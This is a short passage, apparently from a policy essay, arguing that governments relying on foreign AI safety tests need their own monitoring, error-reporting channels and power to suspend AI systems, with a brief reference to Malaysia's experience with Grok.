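A government relying on foreign AI tests would need the same kind of monitoring. Clinics, banks and schools would need somewhere to report errors, and officials would need the authority to suspend a system that a foreign institute had judged safe. Officials would also have to look for problems themselves, since people may report very few of them, as Malaysia found with Grok.
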